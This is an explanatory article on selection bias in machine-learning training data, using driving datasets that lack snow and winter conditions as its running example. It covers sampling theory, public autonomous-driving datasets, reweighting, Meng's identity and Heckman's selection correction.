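# Selection bias in training data and poor performance under unseen conditions such as winter driving

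## What selection bias in training data means

Selection bias in training data is a systematic difference between the examples a machine-learning model learns from and the cases it has to handle later, caused by the way people gather the examples. For example, a car's driving software might learn only from recordings of dry summer roads. When the car is first driven in snow, the lane markings and parked cars are covered, and pedestrians in thick coats stand against a pale background. The software may now miss a pedestrian it would have detected in summer, although no part of the program has broken.

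### How a model learns from examples

Engineers usually use supervised learning to build the part of such software that recognises objects. People collect examples and label each with the right answer, such as whether an image contains a cyclist. A training program then adjusts the numbers inside the model until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible. *Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) illustrates the idea with a newcomer to a Pacific island who wants to tell tasty papayas from bad ones. The newcomer tastes some, notes the colour and softness of each, and looks for a rule that fits the notes. The rule is useful only if it also works on papayas nobody has tasted.

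Two averages express this difference. Write x for an input, y for its label, f for the model and loss(f(x), y) for the penalty when the output f(x) misses the label. The empirical risk is the average penalty over the n training examples:

R_S(f) = (1/n) × [loss(f(x₁), y₁) + … + loss(f(xₙ), yₙ)]

The risk, R(f), is the expected penalty over the whole distribution, with each possible case weighted by how often it occurs. Engineers can compute the empirical risk, R_S(f), but they care about the risk. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) links the two with the identity R(f) = R_S(f) + (R(f) − R_S(f)). Training reduces the empirical risk. The term in brackets, known as the generalization gap, is the amount by which the training score understates the model's true error.

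The training data alone cannot guarantee that that gap is small. According to a UBC lecture, training error in general gives no information about error on new data, because an adversary could create the new data by taking the training data and flipping every label. Some link between the training data and new data must therefore be assumed. The usual assumption is that examples are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that every example, in training and afterwards, is drawn separately from the same distribution.

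The i.i.d. assumption lets mathematicians prove guarantees. Suppose the training program chooses from a finite list of H candidate rules, at least one of which makes no mistakes. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David show that ln(H/δ)/ε examples are then enough to find, with probability at least 1 − δ, a rule whose error rate is at most ε. For a million candidate rules, 99% confidence and a 5% error rate, the formula gives 369 examples. The result holds for any distribution, but the error rate is measured on fresh draws from the distribution that supplied the examples. If all 369 examples came from summer roads, the 5% limit applies only to summer roads. And if snow appears in one case out of a thousand, a rule that fails on every snowy case can still meet the limit. Guarantees for neural networks take more elaborate mathematics, but those that start from the i.i.d. assumption have the same restriction.

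How long the assumption holds depends on the task. *Alice's Adventures in a Differentiable Wonderland* (2024), another textbook, gives the example of car pictures, which satisfy the assumption if they were collected over a short time but not if they span several decades, because car models change. On northern roads, a few months are enough to break the assumption. Amos Storkey writes in the opening chapter of *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (2009) that textbook methods assume either that training and later use match or that a mismatch makes no difference.

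### Population, sample and support

The target population is the set of all cases the model has to handle, for example every kilometre a fleet will drive in a year. This population can be hard to define. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* gives the example of drawing a random sample of spoken English sentences, a population with no list and no clear boundary. Next year's kilometres also have not been driven yet, so engineers can only estimate their mix from past weather, traffic and plans for the fleet.

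In a population sample, every member of the target population had a known, non-zero chance of selection. The chances need not be equal, as Statistics Canada's *Probability sampling* explains. A simple random sample of 25,000 Canadian high school students would contain just over 100 from Prince Edward Island, probably too few for a detailed analysis of that province. A survey designer can sample each province separately and select a larger share of students from Prince Edward Island. Because the designer knows each student's chance of selection, the national figure can still be accurate. Similarly, a company that deliberately records extra driving in snow does no harm, provided it knows how much extra it recorded.

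A sampling method can give some groups no chance of being selected, which is different from giving them a small chance. The course notes *Probabilistic Sampling* describe a student who wants to know what people on campus like to eat and considers having his niece hand out the survey in her philosophy class. Engineering students would then have no chance of being selected. Similarly, driving in snow has no chance of appearing in data from a test fleet that never leaves a desert city.

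Liu, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety*, say that selection bias occurs when the selection process yields a dataset that does not accurately represent the target population. They describe a process that works through the inputs, while Storkey reserves "sample selection bias" for selection that depends on the answer. Cortes, Mohri and colleagues (2008), in *Sample Selection Bias Correction Theory*, allow for both, since in their account cases are drawn from the true distribution and some never reach the learning program. This wider sense suits driving data, where both kinds of selection occur. A fleet that stays in the garage during blizzards selects by input. Annotators who discard images in which they cannot tell whether a dark shape is a person may be selecting partly by answer. Storkey gives a similar example, in which people cleaning a set of handwritten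 characters discard the illegible ones and so lose more of some letters than of others.

The result is a distribution shift, any difference between the training distribution (the mix of cases in the training data) and the deployment distribution (the mix the model encounters in use). In symbols, P_train(X, Y) ≠ P_deploy(X, Y), where X is the input and Y is the correct answer. Selection bias is only one cause of shift. If electric scooters become common in a city after the data is recorded, the distribution shifts even if the engineers sampled carefully.

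The support of a distribution is the set of inputs that can occur under it. In the setting of Cortes and colleagues, selection only removes cases, so the training support lies inside the support of the target population. Snow-covered roads belong to the support of a year's driving in Minnesota, but they belong to the training support only if someone recorded them.

### Why more of the same data does not help

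A sample can also mislead by chance. On an island where 70% of papayas are tasty, the newcomer might taste only bad ones and conclude that all papayas are bad. Chance error shrinks as the sample grows, but selection bias does not tend to. In a simple random sample, the typical error of an estimated share is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size, so four times as much data halves the error.

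*Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared three surveys of COVID-19 vaccination in the United States with official counts of the doses given. One survey recruited about 250,000 Facebook users a week, and by May 2021 it overstated the share of adults with a first dose by 17 percentage points. A Census Bureau survey with about 75,000 responses per wave was 14 points too high. The polling firm Ipsos recruited a panel of about 1,000 people by post from a list of addresses. The panel's estimate was off by 4.2 points, and its margins of error contained the official figure in 10 of 11 waves. The Facebook survey's large sample gave it a very small margin of error around a wrong estimate. For estimating national uptake in April, it was no more accurate than a simple random sample of fewer than ten people.

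The error arose partly because people without a college degree were less likely to be vaccinated, and the Facebook sample underrepresented them by nearly 20 percentage points even after weighting. A reply, *Big data, big problems* (2021), agrees that big surveys don't solve every problem, but objects that the measure behind these comparisons can rise without any increase in sampling bias, because other survey errors also affect it. It also puts the effective sample size in the thousands or tens of thousands of responses a week for problems such as deciding where to send resources. The objection is fair and limits how much of the 17-point error can be attributed to who answered, but the estimate of uptake was still wrong. Similarly, another million kilometres of July driving would not show the engineers how the car performs in winter.

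### Bias without prejudice

In everyday speech and much public discussion of AI, bias suggests prejudice. *Managing Bias in AI* (2022), from the US standards institute NIST, says that technical work most commonly treats bias as a statistical phenomenon. NIST distinguishes systemic, statistical and human bias. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary of the document attributes statistical bias to samples that do not represent the population, and notes that it can occur without prejudice or discriminatory intent.

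Selection bias can also occur in data that doesn't include people, as in rain forecasting. *How Wet-Biased Datasets Shape the Training and Mislead the Evaluation* (2026) examines models that predict rainfall over the next few hours. Their developers often favour wet scenes when they choose training data, so the models learn from data that is rainier than the real climate.

Selection can still lead to unequal treatment. *A Practical Upper Bound on Selection Bias Effects in Medical Prediction Models* (2026) treats a single hospital's patients as the biased source and the US population as the target, and lists income, education and disability status as examples of factors that decide who gets into the data. A model built on those patients may well perform worse for people who rarely reach the hospital. The link between selection and fairness is not automatic, though. *Understanding challenges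 to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) shows that even when the best model for the selected patients is also the best for everyone, its average performance will generally differ between the selected group and the full population, and between subgroups. If a driving model performs poorly in snow, the harm would fall on people who live in snowy places, even if nobody intended it.

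### Rare, absent, or different

"The training data lacked winter" can describe three different problems, and they call for different remedies.

If snow is rare in the training data, the model has some snowy images to learn from, but they have little effect on the average error that training minimises. If one image in a thousand shows snow, getting every snowy image wrong adds only a tenth of a percentage point to the model's training error. Developers can respond by giving each snowy image more weight in the average.

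If the training data contains no snow, snowy scenes lie outside the training support, and reweighting cannot help because there are no snowy examples to weight. Cortes and colleagues prove that reweighting corrects the bias only if every case in the population had a non-zero chance of selection. The model will still return an output for a snowy image, but that output depends on how a rule fitted to dry roads extends to snow. The rule may extend well, but often it does not. Liu and colleagues give the example of a classifier trained on photographs of chairs and bicycles, which loses accuracy on paintings of the same objects although people recognise them easily. The line between rare and absent conditions is also blurred, since a dataset with a few afternoons of light flurries contains snow but no example of a half-buried car at night.

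In a covariate shift, inputs become more or less frequent, but the correct answer for each input stays the same. In Storkey's example, a public smoking ban changes how many people smoke heavily, but not the risk of lung cancer that goes with a given smoking habit. Recognising pedestrians in winter is mostly like this, since a person in a snowstorm is still a person. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) contrasts this with conditional shift, where the relationship between inputs and outcomes changes. For example, a model might use the car's speed and the distance to the vehicle ahead to decide when to brake. On packed snow, the car needs to brake earlier at the same speed and distance. Adding more dry-road examples or reweighting them would only reinforce the wrong answer.

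If the braking model receives a reliable measurement of the road's grip, one rule can be correct in both seasons, and the remaining problem is a shortage of low-grip examples. Selection can also make the answers in the data differ from those in the world. *How Wet-Biased Datasets Shape the Training and Mislead the Evaluation* explains that picking rain scenes by the rainfall that followed changes the relationship the model learns, because a given cloud pattern then precedes heavy rain more often in the dataset than in reality.

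### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose a company trains an object detector on 100,000 labelled images, of which 100 show snow. When the detector is in use, one image in ten will show snow. Its output counts as correct when it matches the image's label. These figures are invented.

| Condition | Training images | Share of training data | Share of images in use | Detector is right on |
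|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 99,900 | 99.9% | 90% | 95% |
| Snow | 100 | 0.1% | 10% | 50% |

Chance cannot explain the shortage. If the company had drawn its 100,000 images independently and at random from those the detector will meet, about 10,000 would show snow, and that count would typically vary by about 95 in either direction. Collecting more images from the same source would not correct the proportions, since a million images would include about 1,000 with snow, still 0.1%. Snow is rare in this dataset but not absent, and it does not change what the labels mean, so "cyclist" is still the correct label for a cyclist in the snow.

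The table does not show why the detector is right on only half of the snowy images. It may have been trained on too few snowy images, or snow may hide objects from the camera, in which case a detector trained on a perfectly representative sample would struggle too. Selection bias accounts only for the accuracy lost because there were too few snowy examples.

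## How collection practices decide which conditions are recorded

The hypothetical detector above had snow in one out of a thousand training images but would encounter it in one out of ten images in use. A gap like that can build up over several steps. Someone has to drive in the right place at the right time, keep the recording, select the frame from hours of video, label it and include it in the data they pass on. Each step can lose snowy images, and the losses multiply. Suppose one kilometre in ten has snow, and four steps in a row each keep snowy images half as often as dry ones. The ratio of snowy to dry images then falls from 1:9 to 1:144, which leaves snow in about 0.7% of the images. If any step removes all the snowy images, later steps cannot restore them.

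These steps are easiest to see in public driving datasets, because their creators published their methods. Companies may train on much larger private collections, so the public datasets are better evidence of how selection happens than of the data used to train a particular company's cars.

### Where and when people drive

*Scalability in Perception for Autonomous Driving* (Sun, Kretzschmar and colleagues, 2019) describes the Waymo Open Dataset, which the driverless-car company Waymo recorded in San Francisco, Phoenix and Mountain View. Of its 798 training scenes, 409 come from San Francisco, 286 from Phoenix and 103 from Mountain View. Snow hardly ever settles in these cities, so the choice of cities ruled out snow-covered roads before recording began.

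Even a dataset recorded in a snowy city can lack snow. nuTonomy recorded the nuScenes dataset in Boston and Singapore, and 55% of the labelled frames come from Boston, where it snows every winter. Yet Pitropov, Garcia and colleagues (2020), in *Canadian Adverse Driving Conditions Dataset*, found no snow sequences in nuScenes. Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues (2019), in *nuScenes*, write that they planned their routes to cover different places, times of day and weather. They list the weather as sun, rain and clouds. Rain appears in 19.4% of the labelled frames.

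*BDD100K* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2018) contains 100,000 videos of 40 seconds each, which tens of thousands of ordinary drivers uploaded through the company Nexar. The videos come from more than 50,000 rides, mostly in populous parts of the United States such as New York and the San Francisco Bay Area. The drivers, rather than a fleet manager, decided when to drive, so snow enters the data whenever one of them drives through it. However, the drivers chose to upload their videos and may differ from people who don't, and empty rural roads get little coverage.

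A large number of clips can also come from a small number of trips. For *Vision-Language Truck Driving Advisories Grounded in Provincial Rules and Forecast Risks* (2026), researchers recorded a freight route through Nova Scotia, New Brunswick, Quebec and Ontario with a dashcam. One part of their data has 1,623 one-minute videos from 35 trips, an average of 46 per trip, so a single storm could fill dozens of videos.

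Time of day also matters. About 81% of Waymo's training scenes were recorded in the daytime (646, compared with 79 at night and 73 at dawn). Night makes up 11.6% of the labelled frames in nuScenes, while Yu and colleagues report roughly equal numbers of day and night videos. Winter days are short in the north, so a team that records mainly in daylight will miss a larger share of winter driving than of summer driving.

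Rules about driving in bad weather can remove any remaining snow from the data. If a company calls in its test drivers when it snows, or a driverless taxi service pauses during a storm, their vehicles don't record those conditions. Researchers sometimes leave out bad weather for good reasons. Cordts, Enzweiler and colleagues (2016) collected street video from 50 cities for *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding*. According to *ACDC* (Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool, 2021), the Cityscapes team argued that adverse conditions need their own specialised techniques and datasets. But a model trained only on Cityscapes gets almost no training on bad weather.

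### Which recordings people keep

Storing all the video from a car with several cameras is too expensive for most owners, so the car's software may upload only the seconds around some event, such as hard braking. The choice of event affects how much winter driving the data contains. Drivers may brake hard more often on ice, which would add winter footage. Uploading video when the detector has low confidence could have the opposite effect, because a detector that misses a snow-covered pedestrian entirely produces no low-confidence detection to trigger an upload.

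People also choose by hand which recordings to keep. Caesar and colleagues picked 15 hours of driving from a large body of recordings, then narrowed those to 1,000 "interesting" scenes of 20 seconds each, about 5.6 hours in all. They looked for busy intersections, construction sites, ambulances, animals and jaywalkers. This gives a model more practice with difficult situations, but the dataset no longer reflects how often they occur in Boston or Singapore traffic. Yu and colleagues instead used a fixed rule, labeling objects in the frame at the tenth second of every video, whatever it showed.

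Yu and colleagues describe the smaller set of BDD100K images, which has a label for every pixel, as 10,000 images from randomly sampled videos. But Sakaridis and colleagues count only 345 night images in it, while about 40% of the images in the set with object labels were taken at night. A random draw from that larger set would contain about 4,000 night images, give or take about 50. Chance cannot explain the difference, so some step between the two sets must have removed most of the night images.

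Dataset developers also leave out faulty recordings. One of Pitropov and colleagues' winter sequences lacked 15 images from one camera, and they did not choose it for labelling. Losing one sequence does little harm, but if cold or slush makes cameras fail more often, a general rule against incomplete recordings would remove a larger share of winter driving than of summer driving.

### Which objects get a label

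A frame that is kept still has to be labelled, and snow can hide the objects in it. In nuScenes, annotators labelled an object only if at least one radar or lidar point fell on it. Lidar is a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses and returns a cloud of points. In clear weather, this rule mainly leaves out objects that are far away or behind something. *How Hard is Snow?* (Tang, Sedwards and colleagues, 2025) explains that falling snowflakes weaken the laser pulses and produce false points. The same rule could then leave a nearby pedestrian without a label, and training would push the model to treat that spot as empty. The Waymo data at least marks "no label zones", so developers can distinguish areas that annotators skipped from areas where they found nothing.

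Sakaridis and colleagues designed a slower labelling procedure for ACDC, a dataset of Swiss roads in fog, rain, snow and darkness. An annotator first labels the bad-weather image, leaving blank every pixel whose class is in doubt. The annotator then uses a clear-weather photograph of the same place and the original video to fill in what they can. Pixels that are still unclear stay blank and count in neither training nor scoring. Labelling took an average of 3.3 hours per image. In BDD100K, annotators labelled bad-weather images the same way as clear ones, and Sakaridis and colleagues regard the resulting labels as unreliable.

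Even with the slow procedure, the model trains only on the parts of a snowy scene that someone could eventually identify. The procedure therefore selects data partly by label, as people did in Storkey's example when they threw away illegible handwriting.

Money also limits labelling. Tang and colleagues could pay for labels on only about 30% of a new set of recordings. They had every validation frame labelled, but only every tenth frame in each training sequence. Labelling a few training sequences completely would have cost the same but covered fewer roads and situations.

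Selection also happens at the last step, when the data is released. *Vision meets Robotics* (Geiger, Lenz and colleagues, 2013) describes the KITTI dataset, six hours of traffic recorded from a station wagon. At first, KITTI's page of raw recordings included only sequences that had 3D object labels or belonged to the training set of one of its benchmarks. Under such a rule, the choice of what to label also affects which recordings other researchers can see.

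### Seven datasets compared

The recording column below gives dates or days for KITTI, ACDC and CADC (the winter dataset by Pitropov and colleagues), and the amount of material for the other datasets.

| Dataset | Place | Recording | Snow | Source for snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | Karlsruhe | 6 hours, including a drive on 29 September 2011 | None, clear weather only | Pitropov and colleagues |
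| Cityscapes | 50 cities | 25,000 labelled images | Mostly clear daytime weather | Sakaridis and colleagues |
| BDD100K | Populous areas of the US | 100,000 videos from over 50,000 rides | 765 of 10,000 pixel-labelled images (7.7%) | Sakaridis and colleagues |
| nuScenes | Boston and Singapore | 15 hours, cut to 5.6 | None | Pitropov and colleagues |
| Waymo Open | San Francisco, Phoenix, Mountain View | 1,150 scenes, 6.4 hours | None as of December 2019 | Pitropov and colleagues |
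| CADC | Waterloo region, Ontario | 3 days in March 2018 and February 2019 | 57 of 75 sequences on snow-covered road (76%) | Pitropov and colleagues |
| ACDC | Switzerland | Several days | 1,000 of 4,006 adverse-condition images (25%) | Sakaridis and colleagues |

The percentages are shares of different totals. The BDD100K figure is based on the images in the pixel-labelled set. That set has far too few night images, so its share of snow images may not match the share in the other videos. The ACDC figure leaves out the clear-weather photographs that accompany the 4,006 images.

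A dataset described as including snow may also contain very little of it. Sakaridis and colleagues write that Oxford RobotCar, a large British dataset, contains a significant amount of night, rain and snow data, but Pitropov and colleagues count only one drive during snowfall in it. A model trained on that drive would have data from only one snowfall on one route.

### Choosing bad weather on purpose

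CADC and ACDC are also selected samples, but the selection favoured bad weather. For CADC, Pitropov and colleagues set out to record winter driving and published 75 sequences from three days. They graded the snowfall in each sequence by counting the isolated lidar points near the car that a filter removed, most of which come from snowflakes. A scan with 25 to 249 such points counts as light snow, and one with 750 to 1,500 as extreme. Eighteen of the sequences show bare road.

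The same car had also recorded more than 400 clear-weather sequences on four days in 2018. Tang and colleagues, from the same university, later used some of these to build a clear-weather counterpart to CADC. CADC itself included none of the clear-weather sequences, so its share of snow reflects what its creators wanted to study rather than how often it snows in Waterloo.

Sakaridis and colleagues built ACDC using only the stretches of video in which the fog, rain, snow or darkness was intense. They then chose about 1,000 images of each condition by hand, looking for complex and varied scenes. Every recording had to show just one of the four conditions. This lets researchers study the effect of each separately, but it excludes snow at night, which is common in northern winters.

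Both datasets are useful for training and testing in bad weather, but neither is a representative sample of a winter. CADC covers three days in one region and includes local details such as a horse and buggy. Adding it to a large set of summer recordings would add snow to the conditions covered by the training data, but only the kinds of snow that fell on those three days.

### What a population sample would look like

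None of the seven datasets is a population sample of the kilometres people drive. To draw one, a team could divide a year's driving in a region into blocks by month, hour, district and type of road. It would then choose blocks at random with known probabilities and send a car to each chosen block's roads at the chosen time, whatever the weather. It would select frames from the video by a fixed rule, as Yu and colleagues did by keeping the frame at the tenth second of each video, and store each frame's probability of selection with the frame.

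Some of these trips would fail because the police had closed the road or the storm was too dangerous. The team would still know which blocks were missing and roughly how much driving they represented. In convenience collection, where people record whatever is easy to record, nobody knows how likely a given drive was to be recorded, so they can't tell from the data alone what is missing.

A strict random sample would be expensive, and it would still contain few rare cases unless the team gave snowy blocks a higher chance of being selected. If snow covers 3% of a region's kilometres, 1,000 kilometres drawn with equal probability would include about 30 with snow.

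When the true frequency of each condition is known, weighting the existing data, so that some examples count more than others, can reduce the error caused by biased collection. Vogel, Achab and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Weighted Empirical Risk Minimization* using ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They deleted training images unevenly across 33 broad categories, then weighted the remaining images using each category's true share. Weighting reduced the error rate from 34.4% to 32.9%. A model trained on all the images had an error rate of 29.7%, so weighting recovered about a third of the loss. Some of the remaining loss may be due to the smaller number of images.

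The method assumes that recorded cases within each category resemble the unrecorded ones. For driving, if the only snow recordings came from a few sunny afternoons after a snowfall, they would have to represent blizzards too.

### How a small correlation ruins a large sample

In 2018 the statistician Xiao-Li Meng published an identity that shows why the size of a dataset offers so little protection. Take all the kilometres in a population and give each a value y, for example 1 if it has snow and 0 if it does not. Let R be 1 for a kilometre that someone recorded and 0 for the others, and let f be the fraction recorded. Then

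error of the mean = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

The error is the average of y over the recorded kilometres minus its average over all kilometres. Here ρ is the correlation between R and y, which is zero if recording is unrelated to snow, and σ is the standard deviation of y over all kilometres.

The error equals the covariance of R and y, divided by f. That covariance is ρ times the standard deviations of y and R, which are σ and √(f(1 − f)), and dividing by f gives the formula. The proof doesn't depend on how people chose the kilometres, so the formula holds for both a careful random sample and a collection of old dashcam clips.

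Suppose a fleet drives 10 million kilometres in a year, 10% of them in snow, and records 100,000. In the recordings, only 4% of the kilometres have snow. (These numbers are invented.) The error is −6 percentage points. With f = 0.01 the square root is 9.95, and σ is √(0.1 × 0.9) = 0.3, so

ρ = −0.06 / (9.95 × 0.3) ≈ −0.02

Most people would ignore a correlation of −0.02 on a scatter plot. It arises here because the fleet recorded 0.4% of its snowy kilometres and about 1.07% of the others. A random sample of n kilometres has a typical error of σ/√n, which is 6 points when n is 25. The 100,000 recorded kilometres therefore estimate the share of snow about as accurately as 25 kilometres drawn at random.

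Recording twice as much driving with the same habits would leave the error at 6 points. Even if the correlation stayed at −0.02 as the recordings grew, the fleet would have to record half of its driving to reduce the error to 0.6 points.

The vaccination surveys that Bradley and colleagues compared allow a test on real data. Each week the Facebook survey reached about one in 1,000 of the roughly 255 million American adults, so f was about 0.001 and the square root about 32. For a share near one half, σ is about 0.5. The survey's 17-point error then corresponds to a correlation of about 0.01, and the 4.2-point error of the small Ipsos panel to less than 0.0002. The Facebook sample was 250 times larger, but its correlation between answering the survey and being vaccinated was some 60 times stronger.

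These figures are rough, because the formula is for unweighted averages while the surveys weighted their answers, and because the total errors include errors from sources other than selection. Even this check is difficult for driving, since no agency counts kilometres driven in snowy conditions the way health authorities counted doses. A company would have to estimate them from weather records and traffic counts.

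The identity applies to averages, and a model can still be good when the average is wrong. The hypothetical fleet still has 4,000 kilometres of driving in snow, which may or may not be enough for a model to learn from.

### Guessing which dataset an image came from

Researchers can compare collections with one another even when no true figure exists. Torralba and Efros (2011) did this in *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias* with a game of guessing which of twelve image collections, including ImageNet, Caltech 101 and PASCAL 2007, an image came from. If all twelve were random samples of the same visual world, a program tested on equal numbers of new images from each should be right about one time in twelve, or 8%. *A Deeper Look at Dataset Bias* (2015) recounts that the collections were easy to recognise.

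*A Deeper Look at Dataset Bias* lists three causes of dataset bias, which also apply to driving data. Capture bias comes from the camera and the collector's preferences for viewpoint and lighting. Label bias arises when people label similar things differently, such as when one team labels a pickup a car and another labels it a truck. Negative bias comes from the other objects in a collection, which are a model's only examples of what a car is not. A detector trained on data without snowbanks is not trained to distinguish a snowbank from a parked white van.

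The differences persist in later collections, even though these are far larger and more varied. Liu and He repeated the game in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias* (2024), using modern neural networks and large collections that were supposed to be less biased. The networks were still excellent at it, according to a follow-up, *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets* (2024). The follow-up examines exactly how the collections differ, including which real-world objects and concepts each one covers.

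If a program can reliably identify which collection new images came from more often than chance, the collections differ. This result doesn't show which collection is closest to the conditions a model will meet, or whether the difference matters for the task. The program might be relying on snow on the road, or on a slight tint from one brand of camera that a pedestrian detector could safely ignore. If the program fails, the collections may still lack the same conditions. Two teams that filmed the same city in the same July might produce indistinguishable collections with no winter images.

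Measuring the harm requires training a model on one collection and testing it on another. Torralba and Efros complained that hardly any papers did so systematically. Yu and colleagues did it for driving, with models that label every pixel. When they trained a model on the German streets of Cityscapes and ran it on American images, it labelled some of the sky as building. It also made mistakes along the bottom of the image, possibly because it had learned how the bonnet of the Cityscapes recording car looked.

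They also ran a more controlled comparison within BDD100K, training each object detector on 30,000 images. The scores are average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and combines the share of objects a detector finds with the share of its detections that are correct.

| Training images | Test: daytime | Test: other hours | Test: city | Test: outside the city |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daytime | 30.6 | 23.6 | – | – |
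| Other hours | 25.9 | 25.3 | – | – |
| City | – | – | 29.5 | 26.5 |
| Outside the city | – | – | 24.9 | 24.3 |

In this experiment, training on images clearly different from the test images did little harm in one case and helped in the other. The detector trained on daytime images scored 7 points lower on images from other hours. But a detector trained on images from those hours scored only 1.7 points higher on them, so most of the drop seems to come from those images being harder. On roads outside the city, the detector trained in the city scored 2.2 points higher than the one trained outside it, perhaps because city images contain more objects to learn from.

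## How selection changes what is learned: the mathematics

A mismatch between training data and use is not always harmful, as the city and non-city detectors in BDD100K showed. The effect depends on what determined which cases got into the data and on whether the model can represent the right answer.

### The selection formula

Let S be 1 for a case that gets into the training data and 0 for a case that does not. Write p(x, y) for how often input x occurs together with answer y in the target population, and p(S=1 | x, y) for the chance that such a case gets into the data. There are two ways to compute the share of all cases that have input x and answer y and also get in, and they must agree:

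p(x, y | S=1) × p(S=1) = p(S=1 | x, y) × p(x, y)

Dividing by p(S=1), the fraction of all cases that get in, gives the training distribution:

p(x, y | S=1) = p(S=1 | x, y) × p(x, y) / p(S=1)

The frequency of a case in the training data equals its frequency in the population multiplied by its chance of selection relative to the average chance. In the running example, snow makes up 10% of the images the system encounters in use but 0.1% of the training images. The multiplier is therefore 0.01 for snowy images and 1.11 for clear ones, so a clear image was 111 times as likely as a snowy one to be selected.

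A model that predicts y from x needs p(y | x), the frequency of each answer for a given input. Dividing the formula by the same formula for x alone gives

p(y | x, S=1) = p(y | x) × p(S=1 | x, y) / p(S=1 | x)

The last fraction is 1 if cases with the same input are equally likely to be selected whatever their answer. The data then contain the right mix of answers for every input they include, even if the mix of inputs is badly wrong.

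### What selection can depend on

Zadrozny (2004), in *Learning and Evaluating Classifiers under Sample Selection Bias*, sorts selection by what S depends on. If S depends on neither x nor y, the data are a random sample. A dashcam that switches on at random moments all year would come close to this.

Selection can depend on the input x alone, as when a fleet stays in the garage whenever its cameras show heavy snow. This produces a covariate shift and leaves p(y | x) unchanged. Zadrozny considers this case the most important in practice, but it requires x to include every variable that affects selection. If the fleet manager bases the decision on a forecast of black ice, which the cameras cannot see, the forecast has to be one of the model's inputs.

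Selecting examples by their label alone distorts p(y | x). Suppose a team keeps every clip with a pedestrian and one in ten of the clips without. Among all clips with a particular dark shape at the roadside, 20% show a pedestrian, so the odds are 1 to 4. In the kept clips the odds are 10 to 4, and a model trained on them will put the chance of a pedestrian at 71%. Kimura and Hino (2024), in *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning*, call this target shift, in which the frequencies of the labels change but the distribution of inputs for each label stays the same. The team can correct for it by counting each kept clip without a pedestrian ten times in training.

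Bias is harder to correct when selection depends on both the image x and its label y. Suppose annotators keep every clear image, but in snow they keep 80% of the dark shapes that are posts and only 20% of those that are people, because posts have straighter edges. If half of the shapes in the snow are people, only 20% of the labelled ones will be. Zadrozny concludes that nobody can learn the right relation from such a sample without extra variables that explain the selection, and those variables must be known for the discarded cases too. Cortes and colleagues derive a formula that would correct the sample exactly if p(S=1 | x, y) were known, but that probability is hard to find. Unlabelled images are enough to estimate how selection depends on x, but to learn how it depends on y, someone has to go back and label a sample of the discarded images.

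### Selection by something nobody recorded

Economists met this problem decades before machine learning did. Heckman (1977), in *Sample Selection Bias As a Specification Error*, a working paper that appeared in the journal *Econometrica* in 1979, studied wages, which researchers observe only for people who work. Suppose that

y = a + b·x + u

where u stands for everything that affects y apart from x. A case gets into the data only if c·z + v is above zero, where z holds the known influences on selection and v the unknown ones. The average y among the selected cases is then

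a + b·x + (average of u among cases with v > −c·z)

If u and v are unrelated, the last term is zero and selection only makes the estimates less precise. If they are related, an ordinary regression leaves out a term that varies with z, so variables that don't affect y can seem to. In Heckman's example, having children affects whether a woman works, so it may seem to affect her wage even when it does not.

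For driving, let y be a car's stopping distance, x its speed and u the unmeasured slipperiness of the road. Drivers who notice ice before setting out may cancel a trip on Sunday but still drive to work on Monday. The recordings would then show longer stopping distances on weekdays, although the day of the week has no effect on braking.

Heckman's remedy is to estimate the missing term and add it to the regression. If u and v follow a joint normal distribution, the term is a constant times φ(t)/Φ(t), where Φ(t) is the case's probability of selection and φ(t) is the height of the normal curve at t. The ratio is large for cases that were unlikely to be selected and falls towards zero as selection becomes certain. An analyst first estimates each case's probability of selection, then computes the ratio and includes it as a variable in the regression.

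The first step of Heckman's method requires information about cases left out of the sample, which for driving means the conditions on days when people stayed at home. The method also relies on the normal distribution and, as Zadrozny points out, applies only to linear regression, so it can't be used for a neural network that processes images. The bias is not always large. In a 1967 survey of American women aged 30 to 44, Heckman found that selection affected estimates of how much they worked, but he found little evidence that it affected estimates of their hourly wages.

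### When selection on inputs does no harm

If selection depends only on the input, the data contain the right answers in the wrong proportions. For some models the proportions don't matter. Suppose the model predicts a number f(x) and the penalty is the squared error. At any given x, the average penalty is

noise + (f(x) − true average of y at x)²

The true relation makes the second part zero at every x, so it has the lowest average penalty for any mix of inputs, whether mostly summer or mostly winter. Tian's slides for *Lecture 3* (2024) give the same argument for models that predict probabilities and credit the first analysis to the statistician Hidetoshi Shimodaira.

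The argument holds only if the model class (the set of rules that training can choose from) contains the true relation and the data cover the inputs well enough to identify it.

A straight line fitted to the curve y = x² fails the first requirement. Suppose the training inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Their variance is 1/12, and the covariance of x and x² is 1/4 − 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/12, so the best line has slope 1. It must pass through the averages, 1/2 for x and 1/3 for y, which makes it x − 1/6. Its mean squared error on the training range is 1/180, or 0.0056. On inputs between 1 and 2, the error is

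∫₁² (x² − x + 1/6)² dx ≈ 1.34

This error is about 240 times as large, although the relation between x and y has not changed. At x = 2 the line predicts 1.83, but the correct value is 4. The line 3x − 13/6 would fit the new range as well as the first line fits the old one, with an error of 0.0056, but the training data give no reason to choose it.

A more flexible model can include the true curve and still fail the second requirement. A model that can fit any curve could fit one that follows x² up to 1 and stays flat at 1 after that. Its training error would be zero, but its error between 1 and 2 would be 2.53, worse than the straight line's. Large neural networks are closer to this flexible model than to the straight line, so their flexibility alone doesn't protect against errors in conditions missing from the data.

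Zadrozny tested four learning methods on the Adult dataset of census records, making people under 30 nine times as likely to be selected as older people. With logistic regression, which models p(y | x) directly, the performance gap between biased and unbiased training shrank as the samples grew. Naive Bayes, which assumes that a person's features are unrelated within each class, got worse as the biased sample grew. A support vector machine, which fits a boundary between the classes, improved with more data but never closed the gap. Decision trees did well, although Zadrozny's analysis had classed them as sensitive to selection.

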